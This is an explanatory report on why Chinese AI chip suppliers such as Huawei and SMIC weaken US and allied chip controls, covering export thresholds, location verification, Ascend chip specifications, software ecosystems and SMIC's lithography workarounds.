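# How Chinese chip suppliers limit AI controls that depend on a few allied firms

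## How do controls on a few chip firms work, and what can escape them?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors. A small number of companies design and manufacture these processors and supply the memory and machinery needed to make them. The leading companies are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A government can therefore influence who can build advanced AI by regulating these companies instead of trying to police every user. A concentration-based control is a rule that binds the few firms that dominate one layer of the supply chain.

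Controls on a few chip firms depend on allied jurisdiction, the combined legal reach of the United States and the partners that host those firms. The controls weaken when buyers can turn to an outside supplier, a firm in the AI chip supply chain that none of these governments can compel to build in a feature. The most important outside suppliers are Chinese, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and SMIC, which manufactures them.

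### The layers of the supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates chip design for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Chips from Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Designers use specialised software from American firms such as Cadence and Synopsys.

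The designer then sends its files to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, compared with 6% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC. Those shares cover all types of chips, so they are only a rough guide to AI chips. They also depend on which companies are counted. IDC (2026) includes companies that manufacture their own designs, and it expected TSMC to hold 44% of that wider market this year.

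A foundry prints many copies of a design on a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. An AI chip may combine several dies. Some dies always fail, and the share of manufactured chips that work is called the yield. Yield matters as much as the size of the factory. If a wafer holds 60 large dies and the yield is 50%, the foundry has 30 to sell. Samsung owns advanced factories, but Counterpoint Research regards better yield on Samsung's newest process as the key to winning advanced orders.

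Processors this fast sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and placed beside the processor. Three companies divide the HBM market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. China's CXMT has grown from 4% to 10% of the ordinary memory market in a year, but it is not listed among the HBM makers.

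A separate step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor and HBM in one unit. TSMC leads in this step too, with a process called CoWoS. IDC reported in March 2026 that TSMC was aiming for a capacity of 125,000 wafers a month.

The factories depend on equipment from other companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the equipment that deposits and etches material on the wafer.

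Finished chips mostly go to a few very large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held roughly a quarter of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Both rent from these large companies, and OpenAI also rents from CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that mainly rents out AI computing power). A rule that binds data centre owners therefore reaches many developers indirectly. The estimates leave out smuggled chips, so they probably understate what Chinese companies hold.

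High market shares make a control easier to administer because the government has to regulate only a few firms. They are weaker evidence that buyers have no other suppliers, since they reflect what customers bought under present conditions. A foundry with 5% of the market could still matter a great deal if that 5% is enough to meet the needs of the buyers a rule targets.

### Denial and mandated features

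Governments can use their power over these firms in two ways. They can block the sale of a product to a buyer (denial), or they can allow the sale but require the maker to build a function into the chip or its software (a mandated feature).

American export controls have worked mainly by denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, requires a licence to export chips above certain performance thresholds to China. The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the size of the numbers the chip is working on. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as

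TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the threshold for the most tightly controlled class. One that performs 300 trillion steps on 8-bit numbers scores the same. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

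Sellers can design chips that stay within the control thresholds. After the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia produced the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS responded in 2023 by assessing chips on both total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The density test catches small but powerful chips that would pass on TPP alone.

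Export controls can restrict chip sales without banning them. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed case by case applications to export chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is one such chip. The exporter must show, among other things, that shipments to China will not exceed half the amount of that product it has sold in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples. These conditions apply to the seller and the customer and do not change the chip itself.

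A mandated feature changes the chip, or at least the software that runs it. The leading proposal is location verification, a method of checking which country a chip is in. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require it. It is meant to counter smuggling, in which, for example, a shell company in Malaysia imports chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

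The favoured technique relies on timing. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem further away. Faking a nearby location would require a copy of the chip's secret key or some other way to answer as that chip. This method is less precise than satellite positioning, but satellite signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to forge.

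Estimates of the cost of location verification vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, a think tank that has promoted the idea, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer, also drawing on IAPS, reports that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and favours centrally run timing checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It judges that the system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but has serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected.

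Location verification shows a regulator roughly where a chip is, and the chip keeps working whatever the result. It does not require a remote off-switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable the chip. If the maker hid such a switch, it would be a backdoor, meaning a hidden way for an outsider to reach, monitor or disable a device. Timing checks also need not expose the data the chip is processing. A government could add a rule that chips failing the check must stop working, and a wary customer may suspect that it will, but this would be a separate function that the Chip Security Act does not require.

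### The power to deny and the power to compel

Under the foreign direct product rules, the US can control goods made abroad if the factory used American technology, software or equipment to make them. In 2019 BIS put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that suppliers need a licence to deal with, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rules to cover foreign-made goods destined for Huawei. Because advanced foundries everywhere depend on American tools, a Taiwanese company making chips for a Chinese customer may need a US licence.

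US controls can reach goods made abroad, as the case of the German engineering group Bosch shows. Two of its subsidiaries made sensors and car software in Germany, in plants whose major components derived from American technology. Between September 2020 and September 2024, Bosch sent about $72 million worth of these goods to Huawei and its affiliates without US licences. In June 2026 BIS announced a penalty of $36 million, half the goods' value. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS partly blamed a compliance team too small to cope with the new rule. Bosch reported itself, which a company with less to lose in the United States might not have done, so the case shows the controls' legal reach more than BIS's ability to detect violations.

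BIS has used the same technique further up the supply chain. In December 2024 it created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking tools and added controls on HBM that, according to the Congressional Research Service, extended to South Korean firms operating in China. The United States also negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to bring their controls on tools closer to its own, though differences remain. The United States and its partners can therefore withhold a great deal from Huawei and SMIC, but they have not always chosen to use this power. In September 2025, for example, CXMT was still off the Entity List and buying American equipment.

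Allied governments cannot make Huawei or SMIC install anything. They can deny products to Chinese buyers through third parties such as ASML, Samsung and Bosch, which obey because they have sales, staff or assets within an allied government's reach. The third party's obedience is enough to block the sale, but a mandated feature needs the cooperation of the company that designs the chip, which has to write the software, protect the keys and let the chip answer the landmark servers. No third party can do this for a chip that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures. ASML can refuse to sell SMIC a machine, but it does not decide which circuits SMIC prints with the machines it already has.

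American officials have some influence over the customers. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned companies that Huawei probably developed or produced its Ascend AI chips in violation of US export rules, and that using the chips therefore risks breaching those rules too. A multinational with American business has good reason to take the warning seriously, but a Chinese company that already buys nothing from the United States has much less. Washington could also try bargaining, for instance by offering Huawei foreign memory in return for location checks, but Huawei could refuse, or Beijing could refuse on its behalf.

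Allied governments can therefore withhold supplies from more chipmakers than they can compel to include particular features, and the limits of controls on AI chips follow largely from this gap. They can reduce the quantity or quality of chips made by suppliers outside their control by withholding tools and memory. But the chips those suppliers still make will have only the features that the suppliers or the Chinese government want.

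### When substitution defeats a control

Substitution occurs when a buyer replaces a chip covered by a control with one from an outside supplier. It defeats the control only if an outside supplier exists, its product is good enough, and it has enough to sell.

American law has long contained a similar test. Under the "foreign availability" provisions in eCFR's *Title 15*, the online edition of the US trade regulations, officials assess whether an item is actually available from a non-US source, in comparable quality, and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. The president may keep the control on national security grounds, but must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the availability. Negotiation suits cases where the rival supplier is in an allied country, but offers little where the supplier is Chinese and its government wants it to grow. The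 test also covers only items controlled for national security, and BIS lists AI chips under regional stability instead. The rules on exports for supercomputers and advanced chip factories contain a limited version of the test, allowing case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product performs the same function, regardless of the quantity available.

How good a chip from outside the controls must be to attract buyers depends on the kind of control. A buyer denied Nvidia's best chips will accept a much weaker one if it does useful work, because the alternative is nothing. A buyer who can still get the better chip, but with a location check in it, has to decide whether avoiding the check is worth the lost performance. The outside chip therefore has to come much closer to the original to attract that buyer on its merits.

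The number of chips that Chinese suppliers can make limits how many buyers can switch to them. A September estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's. At that volume, Huawei can replace Nvidia for some buyers, but not for the world market.

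## Who makes AI chips outside the reach of US and allied law?

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, is the largest AI chip designer that no allied government can compel. In 2019 it launched the Ascend 910, the forerunner of its current AI chips. TSMC manufactured that chip, but American rules have since pushed Huawei towards SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. Several smaller Chinese companies sell competing chips, and the internet companies Alibaba and Baidu design their own.

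### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the 910C. It combines two of the older 910B chips in one package and entered mass production early that year, according to *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) by TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei.

The next generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory, because the two stages of answering a request with a language model place different demands on a chip. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. If each token requires fetching 100 gigabytes, a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second can add at most 40 tokens a second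 to an answer. At 1.6 terabytes a second, the limit is 16 tokens, however fast the processor is.

Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, with cheaper, slower memory, and the 950DT for decode and training. Epoch AI attributes the split to a shortage of HBM, which Huawei has to save for the work that needs it most. The 950PR went on sale in March 2026 in a plug-in card called the Atlas 350. Huawei planned to offer the 950DT on its cloud service from August, a few months early, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026).

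The table compares the Ascend chips with three from Nvidia: the H20, a weakened chip made for China; the H200, which American officials now review case by case for export to China; and the B300, the strongest chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Most of the Huawei figures come from *Ascend 910*, a reference page that compiles Huawei's technical documents, and from Epoch AI. The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and its speeds are Huawei's targets. Most of the Nvidia figures are the company's published specifications. All speeds are theoretical peaks in petaflops (PFLOPS), or quadrillions of calculations a second.

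| Chip | On sale | 16-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 8-bit floating-point speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.78 | not supported | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | second half of 2026 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | planned for early 2027 | about 1 | 2.0 | 288 | 9.6 |
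| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 288 | 8.0 |

On paper, Huawei's 950DT is about three and a half times as fast as Nvidia's H20 at 8-bit arithmetic, with the same memory bandwidth. A Chinese buyer whose only legal Nvidia option is the H20 therefore has little reason to choose it for its hardware alone. The H200, however, is nearly twice as fast as the 950DT and has 20% more bandwidth. The 950DT's disadvantage against the B300 grows at lower precision. At 4-bit precision, which many models tolerate during inference, the B300 reaches 13.5 PFLOPS and the 950DT only 2.

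Huawei claims that its Atlas 350, which reaches 1.56 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision, is 2.87 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). But the H20 has no 4-bit mode. The ratio matches the two products' 16-bit speeds, 425 and 148 trillion calculations a second, so it does not measure the 4-bit performance that Huawei advertises.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is faster at 16-bit arithmetic than both versions of the newer 950, because Huawei cut each processor die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve yield, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. The 950 makes up the lost speed only on software that can use numbers shorter than 16 bits.

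Huawei has since accelerated its plans. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that in September 2026 David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, scheduled the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and a companion chip, the 960PR, for the third quarter. The previous roadmap had a single 960 at the end of 2027. The 970 is due in 2028, with a target of 4 PFLOPS at 8 bits, and the 980 in 2029.

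Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, as the new Rubin generation replaces Blackwell, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. It based that estimate partly on the 970 being the first Ascend chip to approach Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. The chip Wang announced, the 960PR, may narrow the gap in 4-bit speed. According to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026), it will have double the 4-bit speed expected. Huawei had earlier promised 4 PFLOPS for the 960, so the new figure would be about 8 PFLOPS, the speed it had planned for the 970 more than a year later.

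### Linking many chips into one system

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said in Huawei (2025) that the company's long-term strategy was to meet demand with large systems built using whatever manufacturing processes are available in mainland China.

The first such system to sell widely was CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks. Its nearest Nvidia rival, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 chips in one rack. CloudMatrix reaches about 300 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision and the Nvidia system about 180, so Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast with more than five times as many chips. It also uses 3.9 times as much power, according to TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip*. Each calculation therefore takes about 2.3 times as much energy. A data centre with spare electricity can accept that, but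 one with a fixed power supply would get less than half as much computing from Huawei's system as from Nvidia's.

CloudMatrix costs $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip including the network. For the newer chips, Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar, but the two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for decode. *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supplies. If the increase comes on top of Epoch AI's assumed price, the B300 is cheaper on both measures.

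Adding chips helps only if they can exchange data fast enough. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many, and each chip must regularly wait for results from others. Every chip in CloudMatrix can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other, even when all are sending at once. The figure for Nvidia's rack is 900 gigabytes a second.

Huawei could not keep that property in its next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, while messages between distant chips share routes that can become congested. Huawei quotes 1 terabyte a second per chip, but this is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published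 the capacity between the two halves of the network, which outsiders need to judge how well the full system would perform.

This design is better suited to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. When such a model is spread over thousands of chips, each chip holds fewer experts and reads less from memory, and most messages between chips are tiny. Epoch AI thinks a SuperPoD could do well on these models if Huawei's software keeps most of the traffic local. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in The Straits Times, is more confident. He argues that better packaging, networks and software are already narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia.

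The SuperPoD's claimed computing power comes mostly from its number of chips. Huawei told its 2025 conference that the system would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's planned NVL144, as Converge Digest reported. But it would use up to 8,192 chips, about 114 times as many as the NVL144, which has 72 (its name counts the two dies in each chip separately). The version Huawei was due to demonstrate in October 2026 was much smaller than the maximum, with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

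The network uses a lot of power. For the Atlas 960E, a 4,096-chip system announced in September, Huawei (2026) replaced 48,000 conventional optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light, with 5,500 units placed close to the processors. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. For comparison, an entire Atlas 350 card draws less than 600 watts. The 960E should also match the 8-bit speed of the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD with half as many chips, so Huawei depends a little less on large numbers of chips as its chips improve.

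Customers are buying these systems. Huawei had deployed more than 300 of the 384-chip type by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) adds that systems using the 950 have entered commercial use. Wang said there were more than 370 customers but did not name them. Other Chinese companies are following the same approach. Sugon, a server maker, exhibited a cluster of 100,000 domestic AI cards in Shanghai in July, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

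### CANN and the cost of leaving CUDA

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, instead of programming AI chips directly. PyTorch breaks a model into standard operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. For each operation, the chip needs a kernel, a small program tuned to its circuits and memory. Nvidia's CUDA platform provides kernels, tools for writing new ones, and libraries that move data between chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature.

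A simple PyTorch model can move to an Ascend chip with few changes. The move is harder when developers have written custom CUDA kernels to make a model faster, as leading laboratories do. Engineers must rewrite these kernels for Ascend, which has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other arithmetic, then check that the results still match and that the new kernels are fast enough. They also have to divide the model among the chips again, because Huawei's network has its fast and slow links in different places. Poor software can waste most of a chip's computing power. Epoch AI notes that the choice of program for running a model can change its speed more than tenfold on identical hardware.

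Huawei is trying to reduce this work. It has made CANN open source, and Huawei (2026) listed support for PyTorch, for the model-running program vLLM, and for Triton, a language for writing kernels that can work on different makers' chips. The 950 also supports a style of programming closer to Nvidia's, in which many small threads each handle their own piece of data. It can fetch data from memory in blocks of 128 bytes, compared with 512 on earlier chips, so it wastes less bandwidth when a program reads small, scattered items. Even so, Wang counted only 5,270 monthly active developers on Huawei's AI platform in September.

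Export controls may help Huawei's CANN software improve. Nvidia refined CUDA partly because leading AI companies kept pushing its chips to their limits and exposing faults. Chinese laboratories that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same for Huawei, and many of them publish their models, which gives Huawei's engineers more to work with. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for Huawei to catch up in software but thinks it has only just begun, since Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

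### Which models train on Chinese chips?

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, has had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and returned to Nvidia. Its later V4 model runs on the Ascend 950, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its models.

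Training is harder to move to domestic chips because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks, and a fault in one can halt the whole run. A company serving users can divide the work among separate groups of chips and replace a group that fails. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and its peers still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the finished models.

It is possible to train a large model on Chinese chips. In 2025 Huawei described training its Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu announced that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Neither model has been as influential as DeepSeek's main models, and Huawei had the advantage of knowing its own chips. For now, a Chinese laboratory that lost access to Nvidia would find it much easier to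 keep running its existing models than to train new ones.

### The other Chinese designers

Cambricon, which grew out of research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, specialises in AI processors. It shipped about 116,000 in 2025, compared with Huawei's 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Analysts still expect Cambricon to be one of the main winners as Nvidia retreats. Hygon shipped 83,000 AI processors. It also makes general-purpose server processors, using technology it originally licensed from the American company AMD, so it can supply both of the main processors in an AI server.

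MetaX shipped 66,000 chips in 2025. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company's newer C600 entered mass production in May 2026 and that the company describes the manufacturing process as entirely domestic. Moore Threads, whose founder used to run Nvidia's business in China, makes chips for both graphics and AI, and has adapted its software to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Biren designed its first large AI chip for production at TSMC but had to look for another manufacturer because of American controls.

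Alibaba and Baidu design chips mainly for their own data centres. Alibaba set up its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018 and worked with outside design firms on its first AI chips, according to TechPowerUp. T-Head shipped 265,000 chips in 2025, as many as Cambricon, Hygon and MetaX combined. Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped 116,000. Each company is a guaranteed first customer for its own chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, so it can adapt its models once and use them across its cloud. Alibaba and Baidu can therefore replace some of their Nvidia chips without waiting for Huawei's CANN software to mature.

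### Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market

Forecasters expect Chinese chips to dominate the home market in 2026 but differ on how large their share will be. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported a June forecast from TrendForce that gives domestic suppliers 56% of China's AI server market, internet companies' own designs 23%, and foreign suppliers 21%, down from 34% in 2025. Deng does not specify whether these are shares of revenue or of units. By August, TrendForce predicted that domestic suppliers would have 90% of the market for AI accelerators, the processors themselves. It also forecast that Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips would grow by more than 83%, which suggests that the 90% is a share of units.

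The investment bank Bernstein estimated earlier in the year that Nvidia's share would fall from 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026. Bernstein probably didn't measure share by units, because shipment figures cited by Tom's Hardware put Nvidia at 55% for 2025. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at zero. Nvidia had officially shipped no new AI chips to China that year, although smuggled ones were still arriving.

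None of these forecasts measures computing power, and measuring it can give very different results. Nvidia's 2.2 million chips in 2025 outnumbered Huawei's by almost three to one. If every Nvidia chip had been an H20 and every Huawei chip a 910C, Huawei would still have supplied nearly twice as much 16-bit computing speed, while Nvidia would have supplied more than three times as much memory bandwidth.

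A domestic share of 90% in 2026 could reflect the loss of Nvidia's chips as much as the growth of Chinese production. Chinese companies shipped about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips that reached the Chinese market in 2025. Growth of 83% would bring them to about 3 million in 2026. If that is 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.3 million chips, fewer than the year before. This calculation is rough, since TrendForce's high-end category may leave out some of the cheaper chips in the 2025 total.

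## What does the Chinese chip supply chain still need from allied countries?

Chinese chip suppliers can refuse any feature an allied government asks for, but they still use foreign inputs. SMIC makes Huawei's processors with Dutch lithography machines, and Huawei has drawn on stocks of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Even MetaX's supposedly all-domestic C600 was almost certainly made with imported lithography machines, because it entered mass production before Chinese factories had begun testing the first Chinese production machines for printing advanced circuits.

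Allied governments can stop future deliveries of chemicals and spare parts, but they cannot take back machines already running in Shanghai or dies that Huawei already owns.

### How SMIC makes fine circuits with older machines

A lithography machine prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a wafer. The wafer is coated in photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The factory then washes away part of the resist and etches the material underneath. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre). ASML has never delivered one to China, because the United States worked with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep them out. SMIC uses ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. The best of these, called immersion machines, use a wavelength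 of 193 nanometres and hold water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image.

A single exposure on an immersion machine cannot print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre-class chip needs, so the factory builds up the pattern in stages. ("7 nanometres" names a generation of processes, not the size of any part of the chip.) It can expose the same layer several times through different masks. It can also print a row of widely spaced ridges, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two walls of film, which halves the distance between lines, and a second round halves it again.

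*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines slices of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints ridges 128 nanometres apart and divides that spacing by four. This leaves the transistors' fins, the raised strips that carry current, about 32 nanometres apart.

Every extra step takes machine time and could spoil the wafer. The successive patterns must also line up to within a few nanometres. If a process needs 50 extra steps and each leaves 99.5% of the dies unharmed, only 78% of the dies (0.995^50) would survive them, before counting other defects.

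AI chips suffer more than phone chips because their dies are larger. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random, and

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 square millimetres. A process that yielded 50% of dies that size would yield only about 14% of dies as large as those in the Ascend 950, at roughly 400 square millimetres. Designers reduce the loss by including spare cores and switching off faulty ones, so the real gap is smaller.

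Published yield estimates for Ascend chips are low. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which favours tighter controls, put them at 5% to 20% in a 2026 report, compared with 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell. It took those figures from an October 2025 analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Yields may have improved since then, because Huawei has begun selling the 950, which has smaller dies.

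### How far SMIC has come

N+3 has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Ahmad and Wagner. TSMC's N6, a comparable process that uses EUV, has 108 million. SMIC reached that density by shrinking and rearranging the transistors as well as by dividing the lines more finely. The closest wires on N+3 need the fourfold method, while those on N6 need only the twofold one, so SMIC does more work than TSMC for about the same density.

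N6 is itself several generations behind TSMC's best processes. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* places N+3 well short of the 5-nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. The gap is wider in energy use than in density. One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster at whole-number calculations than the Kirin's fastest core and draws 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. The Apple core therefore does more than five times as much work per watt, although its better design accounts for part of the difference.

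The House committee also writes that SMIC has yet to make advanced processors in production volume. This seems inconsistent with the fact that Huawei has sold phones with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class chips since 2023. The claim is easier to defend for 5-nanometre chips, which the committee says China cannot make at scale. There is less evidence that SMIC makes AI chips in volume. According to the analysis the committee cites, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip as of October 2025 had found stockpiled foreign components.

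SMIC can still improve its chips without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a successor to N+3 could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's first 5-nanometre process. But this would require using the fourfold method on more layers, and the step would be harder than the last one. Experts interviewed in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) doubt that further advances would be economic. Cost may not stop SMIC, however, because Beijing subsidises the industry and Chinese buyers cannot order from TSMC. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into a package without shrinking them.

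Allied governments cannot withhold what SMIC has already learned, and that knowledge is spreading to other Chinese chipmakers. Ahmad and Wagner report that, at the Chinese government's direction, SMIC is licensing its N+3 process and the earlier N+2 to its rival Hua Hong. The House committee cites a Reuters report that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, is preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai. That factory was not on the US Entity List when the committee wrote. Controls that name SMIC's factories can therefore miss other companies that use its methods.

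### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's methods still depend on immersion machines, and ASML has an estimated 98.7% of that market. The main Chinese challenger is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company that has absorbed engineers from SMEE, China's established lithography firm, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reported in July that Aishengna had begun production, with plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that the company had delivered the first five for testing in chip factories.

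Five machines is a small number compared with the roughly 130 immersion systems that ASML supplies in a typical year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says the Chinese machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with the repeated patterning that SMIC uses now. Aishengna has not disclosed how fast the machine works or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align layers to within 2.5 nanometres. An analyst quoted by Euronext, the stock exchange operator, said that a factory needs a machine that performs consistently over thousands of wafers, and that a few early units are not enough to prove that.

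Japanese suppliers provide many of the machine's critical components, so the Japanese government could slow the project by restricting their export. Delays in getting parts have limited this year's output to about five machines. Reaching 20 in 2027 would require either continued imports or a Chinese parts industry that does not yet exist.

Factories also need photoresist for every wafer they print. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the type used in immersion machines, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Japanese companies dominate the rest. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so a factory cannot stockpile several years' supply as it can with dies. A Japanese embargo would therefore affect SMIC faster than a ban on new machines. It would also affect factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, since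 they use the same chemicals, which makes it a difficult measure for Japan to take.

China's EUV programme is much further from production. A prototype in Shenzhen generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer as of August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines reach roughly 600 watts. Beijing wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but sources told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

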